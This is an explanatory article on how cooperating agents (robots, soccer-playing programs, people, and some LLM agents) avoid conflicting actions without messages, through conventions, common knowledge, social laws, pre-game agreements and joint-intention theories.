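# Coordinating without messages: how common knowledge and a shared plan let cooperating agents avoid conflicting actions

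## The problem: avoiding conflicts without messages

In implicit coordination, agents that share a goal avoid conflicts without sending messages while they act, whether or not they agreed on a plan beforehand. The agents may be people, robots or computer programs. For example, two robots without radios have to cross a passage one robot wide. One starts at the west end and the other at the east end, and each has to reach the opposite side. There is open floor at both ends, so a robot that comes out of the passage can drive clear. The team succeeds when both robots have crossed, in either order.

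Even so, the two can fail in several ways. If both enter at once, they may collide. If they stop in time, one has to reverse, but if both reverse, they have duplicated a move that only one needed to make, and both are back at the start. If each holds back to let the other through, neither crosses. *Conflict* here means a collision, a duplicated move, or agents each waiting for the other to act. Waiting is a *deadlock* when the team has not reached its goal and someone could act, but each agent waits for another.

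Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, point out that two similar robots at a narrow doorway have several equally good ways through, and that without something to break the tie they can deadlock or oscillate. A rule against collisions does not break the tie. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that two robots, each heading for its goal under such a rule, can approach each other until the gap between them equals the safety margin, then deadlock. Alghamdi and Park (2025), in *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors*, count *N*! possible orders for *N* robots, and the robots have to settle on the same one out of 2 orders for two robots or 120 for five.

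People run into the same conflicts. The philosopher David Lewis gives three examples in *Convention* (1969). Drivers on a two-lane road may crash if some keep left and others keep right. Campers waste effort if two of them search the same ground for firewood. When a telephone call cuts out, nobody gets through if each person waits for the other to call back.

### Two equally good plans

A *joint action* is one action for each agent, all taken at the same time step. For example, the west robot enters while the east robot waits. A *joint plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that specifies what each agent does and when. The passage has two obvious joint plans, one in which the west robot goes first and another with the roles swapped.

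| Step | West-first plan: west robot | West-first plan: east robot | East-first plan: west robot | East-first plan: east robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enter | wait | wait | enter |
| 2 | leave | wait | wait | leave |
| 3 | wait | enter | enter | wait |
| 4 | wait | leave | leave | wait |

Both plans take four steps, and either works if both robots follow it. But the robots can conflict if each picks a plan independently. If the west robot follows the west-first plan and the east robot follows the east-first plan, both enter at step 1. If each instead follows the plan that lets the other go first, both wait for two steps and then enter at step 3. Robots that choose by tossing separate coins will end up in one of these mismatches half the time.

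A *joint policy* is a rule that gives a joint action for every situation the team may be in. For example, the west robot crosses first, and the east robot enters once the west robot has come out. Unlike the plans in the table, this policy works even if a robot is slow, because the east robot's turn depends on what has happened so far and not on the step number. But the tie remains, because a mirror-image policy puts the east robot first. If each robot follows the policy in which the other goes first, both wait forever. Rules about who reverses after a nose-to-nose meeting have the same weakness, because both robots reverse if each follows the version in which it reverses.

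Caution and goodwill don't get the robots across either. Suppose that the team gains 1 when one robot enters and the other waits, gains nothing when both wait, and loses 8 when both enter and collide. Let *p* be the west robot's estimate of the probability that the east robot will wait. Entering is then worth *p* − 8(1 − *p*) on average, and waiting is worth 1 − *p*, so entering is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.9. If each robot puts the chance that the other will wait at 80%, both wait and neither crosses, even though each was right that the other would probably wait. Lewis's payoff tables follow the same arithmetic. Confidence just over 0.5 is enough when all failures are equally bad, but an agent needs more than 0.9 when one kind of failure is much worse.

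He calls such a situation a *coordination problem*. The agents' interests largely coincide, and there are at least two combinations of actions in which each agent would do strictly worse by changing its own action alone, and no agent would gain if any one agent, itself or another, had acted differently. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites a test by Tessera and colleagues of 13 AI models in long simulated tasks. Competence at the task alone did not imply competence at coordinating, even though the agents could talk to each other.

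The robots lack a *convention*, a known rule that picks one of several equally good joint actions. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) relies on ranking the vehicles, so that the higher-ranked one always has priority in a corridor. Lewis reports a human convention from Oberlin, Ohio, where for years the telephone service cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. Having the older person ring back, or the alphabetically first, would have worked almost as well, since the choice of rule mattered much less than everyone in town following the same one.

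### Common knowledge

A convention helps only if the agents know it, and there are several grades of knowing. In the usual formal definition, an agent knows a fact when it is true in every situation consistent with the agent's information. A robot's information consists of the contents of its memory and its sensor readings.

Suppose a technician loads the west-first plan into the two robots on separate days. Both robots now know the plan, a situation philosophers call *mutual knowledge*. This doesn't guarantee coordination, because nothing in the west robot's memory shows that the east robot has the plan too. As far as the west robot knows, the east robot may be about to drive in, so the west robot has a reason to hold back even though the plan puts it first.

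The technician can add a note to each robot's memory saying that the other robot also has the plan. Now everyone knows that everyone knows the plan. But the east robot doesn't know whether the west robot received such a note. If it didn't, the west robot may be holding back for the reason just given, leaving the east robot waiting for a robot that will not come. A second note could tell each robot that the other received the first, but then neither would know whether the other received the second. (The same chain arises in the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals rely on messengers who may not get through.) *Common knowledge* is the whole chain: everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. If K(E) means "everyone knows E", then E is common knowledge when K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and so on are all true.

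Common knowledge doesn't require infinitely many notes. The technician could create it by loading both robots at once, side by side, with each robot's camera on the other and both equipped to draw the same conclusions from the scene. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, notes that if two people are both present when something happens and see each other there, it becomes common knowledge between them. Open announcements also create common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may suppose that nobody else does. When one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, even though the others learn nothing new about the instructor. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) makes the same point with the story of the emperor's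 new clothes, where the child's remark turns what each onlooker has privately seen into common knowledge.

Aumann also gave a test for common knowledge that takes finitely many steps when there are finitely many possible situations. The test starts with the actual situation and adds every situation that some agent cannot tell apart from it. It then does the same for each added situation until there are no new ones to add. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every situation in the resulting set.

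He shows how far this can be from mutual knowledge with an example of four equally likely situations, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first person can tell only whether the situation is one of *a* and *b* or one of *c* and *d*. The second can tell only whether it is *d*. Each is asked how probable it is that the situation is *a* or *d*. If it is *a*, the first answers 1/2 and the second answers 1/3, and each can work out the other's answer. But the second person cannot rule out *c*, and in *c* the first could not tell whether the second's answer was 1/3 or 1. So both know both answers, but the second does not know that the first knows. Aumann's test gives the same result. In *a* the first person cannot rule out *b*, in *b* the second cannot rule out *c*, and in *c* the first cannot rule out *d*, where the second's answer is 1.

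What the common knowledge is about also matters. Two robots in plain view of each other may have common knowledge of where they are and where they are going, but not of who goes first. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) proves a similar result for two agents that must agree on a number. One starts with 0 and the other with 1, and they exchange these values over a reliable channel, so the inputs are common knowledge. One agent then chooses either the smaller or the larger value as its output. The chosen value is not common knowledge unless the agent's rule for choosing it is.

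David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that people can act together only if they know what to expect of one another. His example was two men rowing a boat who find a common stroke without any promise. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store and must each think of a meeting place that both are sure is obvious to both. Lewis built on Hume and Schelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces his full definition of a convention, which requires common knowledge that everyone conforms to a regularity, expects the others to conform, and wants everyone to conform provided nearly everyone does. It must also be common knowledge that people would have wanted general conformity to some alternative regularity if nearly everyone had followed that one instead. Later critics attacked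 the common knowledge requirement, and Lewis himself came to think the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because he had described shared grounds for beliefs that could be false. Friedell had worked out a mathematical treatment of common knowledge in 1967, and Aumann independently developed his own in 1976.

### Actions that can fail

Each action in the table of plans has a *deterministic effect*, meaning that it has exactly one possible result in a given situation. When effects are deterministic, two robots that have the same plan and start at the same time don't need to see each other, because each can tell from the step number where the other is.

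An action has a *stochastic effect* when it has several possible results, each with a probability. On a dusty floor, for example, "enter" usually takes a robot into the passage but sometimes leaves it spinning its wheels at the mouth. If the west robot slips at step 1 of the west-first plan, its next move, which should have taken it out of the passage, only takes it in. It is still inside at step 3, when the east robot enters on schedule, and they collide even though both followed the same plan and the plan was common knowledge. A joint policy that has the east robot wait until the west robot comes out prevents this.

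The policy in turn depends on what each robot can see. A *private outcome* is a result that the acting agent sees and its teammates do not. Suppose the passage has a bend in it, and the west robot's wheel jams at the far end. The west robot detects the fault and waits for the east robot to come through instead. The east robot could cross at any time, but it cannot see the fault and keeps waiting for the west robot, so the two are deadlocked. A time limit does not safely fix this, because a robot that stops waiting and enters may meet a partner that was only delayed. How long to wait depends on how likely delays are. *GenCoord* (2026), on AI agents that act in a physical setting, counts information as private only when the partner cannot observe it but needs to know its consequences to choose compatible work. A slip on the open floor after both robots have crossed would not qualify.

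### Before acting and while acting

A team can communicate before acting, to agree on a plan, and while acting, as when a robot radios that its wheel has jammed. Coordinating without messages excludes only communication while acting, so the robots may agree on anything before they set out. Lewis observes that this agreement need not involve promises. If two people tell each other today where they intend to be tomorrow, each has a reason to go there, and each has seen that the other understood. The robots may also watch each other while acting, because observation involves no message. Alghamdi and Park's robots, for example, infer from position and speed whether another robot is entering the corridor or yielding.

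*Path finding* is the problem of routing several agents over a map to their destinations without collisions. In the classic methods, as Chandra and colleagues describe them, a central planner with a full view computes the joint plan before anyone moves. AI agents that write software together can also agree early on who does what. *CooperBench* (2026) found that pairs of coding agents avoided conflicts by dividing up files or sections of code, and that when both explicitly acknowledged the split, each had something to rely on while working alone. This behaviour was rare, and largely absent from the failed runs.

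Researchers hold three views about how much a team must communicate once it has started work. The first view is that agreement in advance is enough, because a plan or policy that everyone knows already fixes each agent's part. The second view is that a team must keep communicating, because its members' beliefs about the plan and each other's commitments can diverge as the work goes on. These mutual beliefs are central to Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans theory of 1996, which *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) summarises. The third view is that each agent can work out a plan for the whole team alone, without prior agreement, by taking the others' perspective. In *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026), an agent assumes that another agent will recognise the plan and continue it. The views differ on whether the plan must be common knowledge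 or a weaker condition is enough, on what changes when actions can fail, and on whether agents that developers have trained or prompted separately will settle on the same plan.

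## The view that agreement in advance is enough

Messages add least when the agents already share a goal and a full description of their situation, and lack only a way to choose among equally good joint actions. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, formalized this case as a *multiagent Markov decision process*. The model consists of the agents, the team's possible states, each agent's available actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward that the whole team shares. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action.

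### Ties between joint actions

Since the agents share the reward, a planner can treat the team as a single agent whose actions are the joint actions. Ordinary planning methods then give every state *s* a value V(*s*), which is the most reward the team can expect from that state onwards:

V(*s*) = R(*s*) + γ · max over *a* of Σ P(*t* | *s*, *a*) V(*t*)

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, P(*t* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that joint action *a* leads from *s* to *t*, and the sum runs over all possible next states *t*. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Value iteration* starts from a guess at the values and applies the equation repeatedly until they converge. The joint actions that reach the maximum in a state are optimal there, and a joint policy that takes an optimal joint action in every state is optimal overall.

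Suppose that the two robots at the narrow passage earn a reward of 1 when both have crossed, that a collision ends the attempt with nothing, and that γ is 0.9. An orderly crossing takes four steps, so the start is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. If both robots wait for one step and then cross in good order, the result is worth 0.9 times as much, or 0.590. The four joint actions at the start then have these values:

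| | East robot enters | East robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| West robot enters | 0 | 0.656 |
| West robot waits | 0.656 | 0.590 |

Boutilier calls an agent's action *potentially individually optimal* in a state if it belongs to at least one optimal joint action there. At the start, "enter" and "wait" both qualify for each robot, but two of the four combinations are not optimal, so the robots face a coordination problem. Once the west robot is inside the passage, the problem is gone, because the only optimal joint action is for the west robot to leave while the east robot waits. Agents can also have several potentially individually optimal actions without a coordination problem if every combination of them is optimal, as when two robots far apart on an open floor can each pass a chair on either side.

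In each state, the agents face a small game whose payoffs are the long-run values. They need a convention only in states where several joint actions are tied for best and the agents do worse if they aim for different ones. In the simplest such game, two agents each choose left or right and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two robots carrying a table towards a pillar face this game, since both have to pass the pillar on the same side.

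### Breaking the tie by rank

Boutilier's model allows a simple convention that works for any such game. The designer ranks the agents and also ranks each agent's actions. The first agent takes its highest-ranked action that belongs to an optimal joint action. The second agent takes its highest-ranked action that is optimal given the first agent's choice, and so on down the ranking. This is the *lexicographic convention*, named after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then by their second. No agent has to announce its choice or observe another's, because each works through the whole procedure alone and then performs its own part.

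If the table carriers rank agent 1 above agent 2 and left above right, agent 1 goes left. Agent 2 can work this out, and its only optimal action is then to go left too. At the passage, if the west robot ranks above the east robot and "enter" above "wait", the west robot enters and the east robot waits. The robots need the ranking of agents because both would enter if they ranked only the actions. The table carriers could manage without it, since both would still go left.

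The procedure always yields an optimal joint action. It starts with the set of all joint actions that are optimal in the present state. The first agent picks an action that belongs to at least one of them, so its choice rules out some but leaves at least one. Each later agent narrows the set in the same way, and after the last agent's choice exactly one joint action from the original set remains. All the agents arrive at the same joint action because they run the same procedure on the same set.

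Agents that choose at random among their potentially individually optimal actions do much worse. Two agents in the left/right game match only half the time, and five agents who all have to pick the same side match once in 16 tries. Agents can try again if a mismatch is harmless and everyone can see it, but two robots in a narrow passage may not get a second try. Boutilier considers ways of learning a convention as well as imposing one. Two agents who toss coins until they match, and then keep repeating the choice that worked, need two tries on average to match.

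The guarantee requires the agents to have the same model of the task, or they may compute different sets of optimal joint actions. Even a rounding error could cause this, because a robot that computes 0.6561 for one order of crossing and 0.6560 for the other finds no tie and never applies the convention. The agents also need to observe the full state, because if only one robot detected a failure, the two would apply the convention to different situations. And they need to be able to tell each other apart, because two identical robots that both identify themselves as number 1 will both enter.

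Kok, Spaan and Vlassis (2002), in *An approach to noncommunicative multiagent coordination in continuous domains*, state the convention with the further condition that the rankings are common knowledge, which they concede is a strong assumption. They add that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which is a practical obstacle. Eleven soccer players with five actions each have almost 49 million joint actions. To deal with this, they use a *coordination graph*, which links only agents whose actions affect each other's payoffs. Each player then solves a small problem with its neighbours and can ignore the rest of the team.

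In the original method for solving such a graph, neighbours send each other their payoffs and decisions. An agent works out its best action for every combination of its neighbours' actions, passes on the resulting payoffs, and drops out of the problem, and the next agent does the same. Kok and colleagues remove the messages by giving each agent the payoff functions of everyone it is connected to, directly or through others. Each agent then works through the whole elimination itself until it finds its own best action. Every agent must compute more, but they can all do it at once instead of waiting their turn.

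### Allowing for failure to coordinate

The values in the passage table depend on a hidden assumption about when the robots coordinate. The 0.590 for waiting together is correct only if they coordinate at the next step, and the 0.656 for the start only if they coordinate right away. This is the central difficulty in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999): agents cannot tell how good a situation is until they know how they will handle the coordination problems in it.

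Suppose the robots have no convention and each tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to enter. Half the time exactly one of them enters, which is worth 0.656. A quarter of the time both wait, and they face the same problem one step later. In the remaining quarter they collide. The value V at the start therefore satisfies V = 0.5 × 0.656 + 0.25 × 0.9V, which gives about 0.423.

The robots might also have a wide tunnel farther away, in which they can pass each other. Crossing by the tunnel takes six steps, so it is worth 0.9⁶, or 0.531. The narrow passage is worth 0.656 to robots with a convention and 0.423 to robots that toss coins, so the first team should use the passage and the second should take the tunnel. A planner that assumed coordination would send both teams into the narrow passage.

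Boutilier's solution is to include the condition of the *coordination mechanism* in the description of the state. The mechanism is whatever the agents use to settle on a joint action. Value iteration then runs on this larger set of states. This lets the agents weigh the chance of miscoordination, and its short-run and long-run consequences, before they enter a situation that requires coordination, and avoid it if the risk is too high.

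Repeated trips can change which route is better. Suppose the robots toss coins only until one of them has gone first without a collision, and then keep that order on all later trips. Until the order is settled, an attempt at the narrow passage ends in an orderly crossing two times out of three. Suppose also that each trip starts afresh with its own reward, and that a collision spoils only the trip on which it happens. Over two trips, taking the tunnel both times is worth 1.063, while trying the passage first is worth 1.038. Over three trips, the tunnel is worth 1.594, while trying the passage first is worth 1.652. Robots with enough trips ahead of them should therefore risk a collision now to establish a convention they can use later.

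### Laws that leave the plan open

Boutilier's agents work out a complete policy for one common task. A designer cannot count on this when different people program the robots and give them different tasks. A looser kind of agreement is a *social law*, a set of restrictions that all agents obey. Each agent makes its own plans within these restrictions. Shoham and Tennenholtz gave a preliminary account of how to compute such laws in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and presented the full theory, along with traffic rules for robots, in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995).

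They had in mind a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed separately by members of the department. A single programmer could not foresee every interaction among them, and would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. Robots without any rules would have to negotiate, or appeal to a central controller, at every encounter. If all robots keep to the right of a path, by contrast, none of them meet head-on and none of them need to say anything. (The rule is no help in a passage one robot wide, where the robots need a rule about who goes first.)

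Shoham and Tennenholtz study robots on an *n* by *n* grid. A robot can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is, and two robots collide if they are on the same square. Each robot receives destinations at random times. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes *c* units of each, where *c* is greater than 1.

Their first law needs no sensors. All robots move constantly along one closed loop that passes through every square of the grid, so each robot eventually reaches every destination. They can't collide because they all move in the same direction at the same speed. But the law leaves nothing for a robot to decide, and it is slow. On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps to get there.

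Another solution would be to rank the robots by number and let each one move only in its own time slot. Shoham and Tennenholtz reject this because it would multiply journey times by about the number of robots, because robots could block each other's way, and because they want robots to come and go without the rest being reprogrammed.

The second law works much better, but the robots must be able to see others one square away. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, running right and left in alternate rows and down and up in alternate columns. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its destination. Inside the block, it follows a set pattern of movement that includes a long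 wait. Simpler rules borrowed from human drivers fail here. For example, if each robot gives way to the one on its right, four robots that reach a crossing from four sides will all wait forever.

With this law, a journey that would take a lone robot *t* steps takes at most *t* + 2*n* steps, plus a term that becomes negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows. A trip of length *n* therefore takes up to about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. The extra energy is negligible on long trips because a waiting robot can switch itself off. These results hold if there are few robots for the size of the grid, with their number growing no faster than the square root of *n*.

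The long wait is meant to save energy. If restarting takes little energy, with *c* at 1.5 for example, the designer can drop the wait, and a journey then takes only about *c* times as long as it would for a lone robot. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that use little energy to accelerate may matter more than building a sophisticated communication system for them. For crowded grids, where the number of robots grows in proportion to *n*, they give a stricter law that gets any robot to any destination within 4*n* steps, but a robot with several destinations may miss some of them on one circuit and have to go round again.

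The same trade-off appears in their general theory, where a law lists actions and the conditions under which each is forbidden. The designer chooses the states that agents may need to reach, such as being at a certain workstation. A law is *useful* if every agent can get from any of these states to any other by a plan that obeys the law and succeeds whatever the others lawfully do. A stricter law lets each agent predict more about the others but leaves it fewer actions to plan with. For example, a law that forbids all movement prevents every collision, but it is not useful because no agent can get from one workstation to another.

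Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems with no known fast general method. Their proof takes a logical puzzle, in which a long list of conditions must all be made true at once, and encodes it as a chain of states. Each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways, and each way becomes an action that moves an agent one link along the chain. The action works only if the law forbids the actions that stand for its opposite. An agent can reach the end of the chain under some law exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to find laws would also be a fast way to solve all such puzzles.

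This matters less than it would for a plan, because the designer computes the law once, before the agents start. The problem also becomes tractable when only a few actions can change any given state, the number of states to be reached has a fixed limit, and short plans with predictable steps connect those states. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm that produces useful laws for any grid with obstacles that is *2-connected*, meaning that blocking any single square does not cut the grid in two. The narrow passage fails this condition because one blocked square inside it separates east from west.

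All of these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how much damage a few disobedient agents could do.

### The locker-room agreement

A traffic law can stay fixed, but a team with an opponent has to change what it does as the situation changes, and may have no time to discuss it. Stone and Veloso (1999), in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, studied this problem in simulated robot soccer. They describe tasks in which a team alternates between periods when its members can freely share everything they know and periods of action when messages are few or unreliable and stopping to wait for one hurts the team. Their other examples are search and rescue and space missions with several craft.

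In the soccer simulator, a separate program controls each of the 11 players on a team. The players see only part of the field, and their sensors and movements are noisy. All 22 players share one channel, and each can act every 100 milliseconds but hear at most one message every 200. If everyone talks as often as possible, a player hears one of every 42 messages.

Before the game and at half-time, the team can make a *locker-room agreement*, a set of rules of which every player stores an identical copy. The agreement defines several *formations*, each made up of 11 *roles*, such as left midfielder or goalkeeper. Each role has a home position on the field and a range around it. Soccer formations are named for their numbers of defenders, midfielders and forwards, so a 4-4-2 has four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards, plus the goalkeeper.

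Stone and Veloso built flexibility into the agreement to answer the charge that pre-set team plans are inflexible and break easily. A player can choose where to stand within its range, depending on where the ball is or which opponent it is marking. Players can also swap roles. If roles were fixed, a player who had chased the ball across the field would have to run all the way back, even though a teammate might already be near the empty position. The agreement again includes a ranking that everyone knows, here of roles by importance. A player normally moves only into a more important role than its own, but it decides for itself whether the move is worth the effort.

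For recurring situations, the agreement contains *set plays*, which are short joint plans. For example, the referee's announcement of a corner kick triggers a play with five roles, each with a place on the field and something to do when the ball arrives. The players assign the roles in the way that requires the least total movement from the home positions of their current formation. They can agree on this assignment without a message because they all know the formation and use the same method. The play can go ahead with one role unfilled, unless it is the role of the player who kicks the ball back into play, which has a special procedure.

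A team can also agree in advance to change formation on a cue that every player can follow. The team that Stone and Veloso entered in the 1997 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, started in a 4-4-2 formation. If it was behind by at least as many goals as there were minutes left, it switched to an attacking 3-3-4. A team two goals down would therefore switch with two minutes left. If it was ahead by at least that many, it switched to an 8-2-0, with eight defenders and no forwards. Each player tracks the score and the time independently, so all 11 can switch at once without an order.

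### Results on the field

Stone and Veloso tested the flexible agreement against a rigid one, in which players had fixed positions and no set plays. The players were otherwise identical. Both teams used a 4-4-2 formation, and each comparison consisted of 38 ten-minute games.

| Team playing against the rigid team | Won | Drawn | Lost | Goals for | Goals against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible positions and set plays | 34 | 3 | 1 | 223 | 82 |
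| Flexible positions only | 26 | 6 | 6 | 157 | 87 |
| Set plays only | 28 | 5 | 5 | 187 | 108 |

Each feature gave a clear advantage on its own, and the two together gave a larger one. The result counts against the idea that an agreement made in advance has to be rigid. It doesn't show that a silent team can do as well as one that talks, because the experiment varied the agreement's flexibility, not whether the players could send messages.

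The designers also played six formations against one another, with 24 games for each pair. The 8-2-0 formation had the best ratio of goals scored to goals conceded, at 156 to 96. The 3-3-4 formation scored 308 and conceded 267. They used these results to choose formations for the end of a game, since a team that is ahead mainly needs to avoid conceding and a team that is behind needs to score. One advantage of agreeing early is that the designers could test the alternatives over hundreds of games, which no team could do during play.

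At RoboCup-97 the team, CMUnited-97, came fourth out of 29. It won its first five games, lost the semi-final 6–0, and lost the match for third place 2–1 in overtime. Its scores in these seven games total 62–14, though the paper's abstract gives 67–9 over six games. The fifth win was the most informative, because the opponent was a second team from the same laboratory, identical except that it lacked flexible positions, role swaps and set plays. That team had won its four previous games by a combined 49–4, and CMUnited-97 beat it 6–0. Stone and Veloso do not treat tournament results as scientific evidence and rely on the controlled games instead.

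The semi-final shows the value of a break for discussion and the danger of a fixed rule. AT-Humboldt, the eventual champion, had found a way to kick the ball harder than the simulator's designers had intended, and no team could stop its shots. After watching it play, the Carnegie Mellon researchers changed the agreement so that their team would start defensively, and AT-Humboldt scored fewer goals than in any of its other games. But the rule about the score still applied, so near the end the losing team switched to its attacking formation. The players coordinated the switch perfectly, but it probably made things worse, and Stone and Veloso think the score might otherwise have been closer.

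### The messages that remained

CMUnited-97's players sent each other messages during play. They asked for their teammates' locations or the ball's, and announced that they were going for the ball, passing to a certain place, or taking or leaving a position. Every message also gave the sender's role, the formation it believed the team was using, and when the team had adopted it. If two players disagreed about the formation, the one with the older information switched to the newer formation.

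This was necessary because the agreement could not guarantee that the players would stay coordinated. A player could miss a cue, and role swaps could leave its list of who was playing where out of date. A player knew only its own role for certain. Stone and Veloso therefore designed the players to perform only somewhat worse when their beliefs about the team were wrong, and never to stop and wait for a reply. If a player asked a teammate for its position and heard nothing, it would pass to its best guess of that position.

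Messages also let a team change formation on one player's judgement, without a public cue. In tests of 50 such changes, a midfielder announced the change once, and the whole team took 1.3 seconds on average to switch, and 7.9 seconds at most. When the goalkeeper announced it from the far end of the field, fewer than half of the teammates heard it directly, and the others learned of it from later messages. The average rose to 3.4 seconds and the maximum to 23.8. A switch based on the score and the clock has no such delay, but the designers have to anticipate the reason for it before the game.

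Even using the channel depended on prior agreement. If ten teammates answer a question at the same moment, the player who asked hears only one reply. The locker-room agreement therefore staggered the replies by player number. When player 8 asked the whole team a question, player 9 answered at once, player 7 after 0.2 seconds and player 10 after 0.4. In 50 trials, this raised the average number of replies heard from 1 to 8.1 out of 10.

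A team can do without some of these messages if its players are more predictable. In the soccer team of Kok and colleagues, only the player with the ball chooses what to do. Every other player moves to a position that depends on its fixed home position and on where the ball is. The player with the ball knows all the home positions, so it can work out where its teammates are heading and choose a pass without asking. The drawback is the same loss of freedom that Shoham and Tennenholtz found on the grid, since ten of the eleven players can do nothing else. Kok and colleagues had tried the method only in simple situations, with results they call promising. The method also requires all the players involved to see whatever determines their roles, at least to a good approximation, but a soccer player has a limited field of view.

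## The view that a team must keep talking

A soccer player who cannot see a teammate can still work from a plan, but the plan contains nothing that the teammate has discovered since kick-off. Researchers who think a team must keep communicating start from such discoveries. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, distinguish teamwork from mere coordination by comparing traffic with a convoy. Drivers on a busy road act at the same time, coordinated by signs and rules, but they are not doing anything together, as they would be if they had decided to travel somewhere as a convoy. By this standard, robots that only obey Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws are not a team.

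### Why the convoy falls apart

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes a convoy of two cars. Driver B doesn't know the way home, so driver A leads until B recognises the route. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and there is *mutual belief* between them that each has this intention. Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that it can be false.

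This agreement doesn't keep the convoy together. If A realises they don't know where B lives, A can no longer lead and drops the goal. The agreement doesn't stop A from then speeding away and leaving B puzzled. Or B may recognise a street, consider the goal achieved, and pull over while A wonders what went wrong.

Even considerate drivers who make no such discovery can get into trouble, because each knows that the other might have made one. If A takes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B's engine starts to smoke, B may be afraid to stop, since A could conclude that B now knows the way.

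### Joint persistent goals

Levesque and colleagues build their solution on the commitment of a single person. Someone has a *persistent goal* to bring about *p* if they believe *p* is false, want it to become true, and keep wanting this until they believe that *p* is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for wanting it no longer holds.

This cannot be extended to a team simply by replacing belief with mutual belief throughout. Suppose that A alone discovers that *p* is impossible. A has to drop the goal, but the resulting definition requires both drivers to keep it until they mutually believe that *p* is impossible, and B does not yet believe this. A team whose members can make private discoveries could therefore never be sure of satisfying the definition. Letting members quit as soon as mutual belief lapses would be no better, because any doubt about the other driver would then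 end the agreement.

The final definition asks less of each member. A member has *p* as a *weak goal* if one of these holds:

- The member believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to become true.
- The member believes that *p* is true and wants the team to mutually believe this.
- The member believes that *p* can never be true and wants the team to mutually believe this.

A team has a *joint persistent goal* to bring about *p* when its members mutually believe that *p* is false, that they all want it to become true, and that each of them has it as a weak goal. The last of these beliefs must hold until they mutually believe that *p* is true, impossible or no longer relevant. In Tambe's version in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), a member who privately finds that the goal has become irrelevant must also get the team to mutually believe this.

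A member who privately finds the goal achieved or impossible is therefore not free to leave. Its commitment to the goal becomes a commitment to make the goal's status mutually believed, which lasts until the member succeeds. This doesn't always require a message, because agents who witness something together don't need one. But teammates did not witness a private discovery, so the member usually has to tell them. For example, when the west robot's wheel jams beyond the bend in the passage, a joint commitment to the west-first plan would require it to radio the east robot, which would end the deadlock.

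The duty also gives the other members a reason to keep working. B can follow A through a strange turn because A is committed to speaking up if the trip becomes pointless. B may waste some effort before A's message arrives, but if both drivers quit at the first suspicion, the convoy would rarely reach its destination.

A *joint intention* is the members' joint persistent goal to perform an action while mutually believing throughout that they are performing it. Levesque and colleagues use this definition to explain small signals in human teamwork, such as "ready" before two people lift a piano, or "uh-huh" from someone receiving instructions.

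In *Teamwork Design Based on Petri Net Plans*, Palamara, Ziparo and colleagues applied the theory to Sony's robot dogs, which had to pass a ball to one another. The passer grabs the ball and turns while the receiver moves into position, and both confirm that they are ready before the kick. If the ball rolls away from the passer, the passer must notify the receiver, and both then abandon the pass and assign the roles again. Without that message, the receiver would keep preparing for the pass.

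### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal specifies little about how the team will reach it, so members who agree on a goal may still choose methods that cancel each other out. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) therefore describes the plan in more detail. It treats avoiding conflicting actions as necessary for collaboration but not sufficient, since agents may also have to decide together how to do the task and who does which part.

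Their main example is a dinner. Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. A complete *SharedPlan* for the dinner requires these beliefs and intentions:

- Kate and Dan mutually believe that each intends the two of them to make dinner, and they agree on the *recipe*, meaning the set of steps that make up the task.
- Whoever does a step has a full plan for it and believes that they can carry it out.
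- The other believes that some way of doing the step is within the first one's abilities, without having to know which, and intends that the step succeed.

Kate therefore does not need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but she has to believe that he can. Both must know the details of the dessert. Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Kate intends to make the appetizer, and intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. If she is about to use the only suitable pan, her second intention gives her a reason to check with him.

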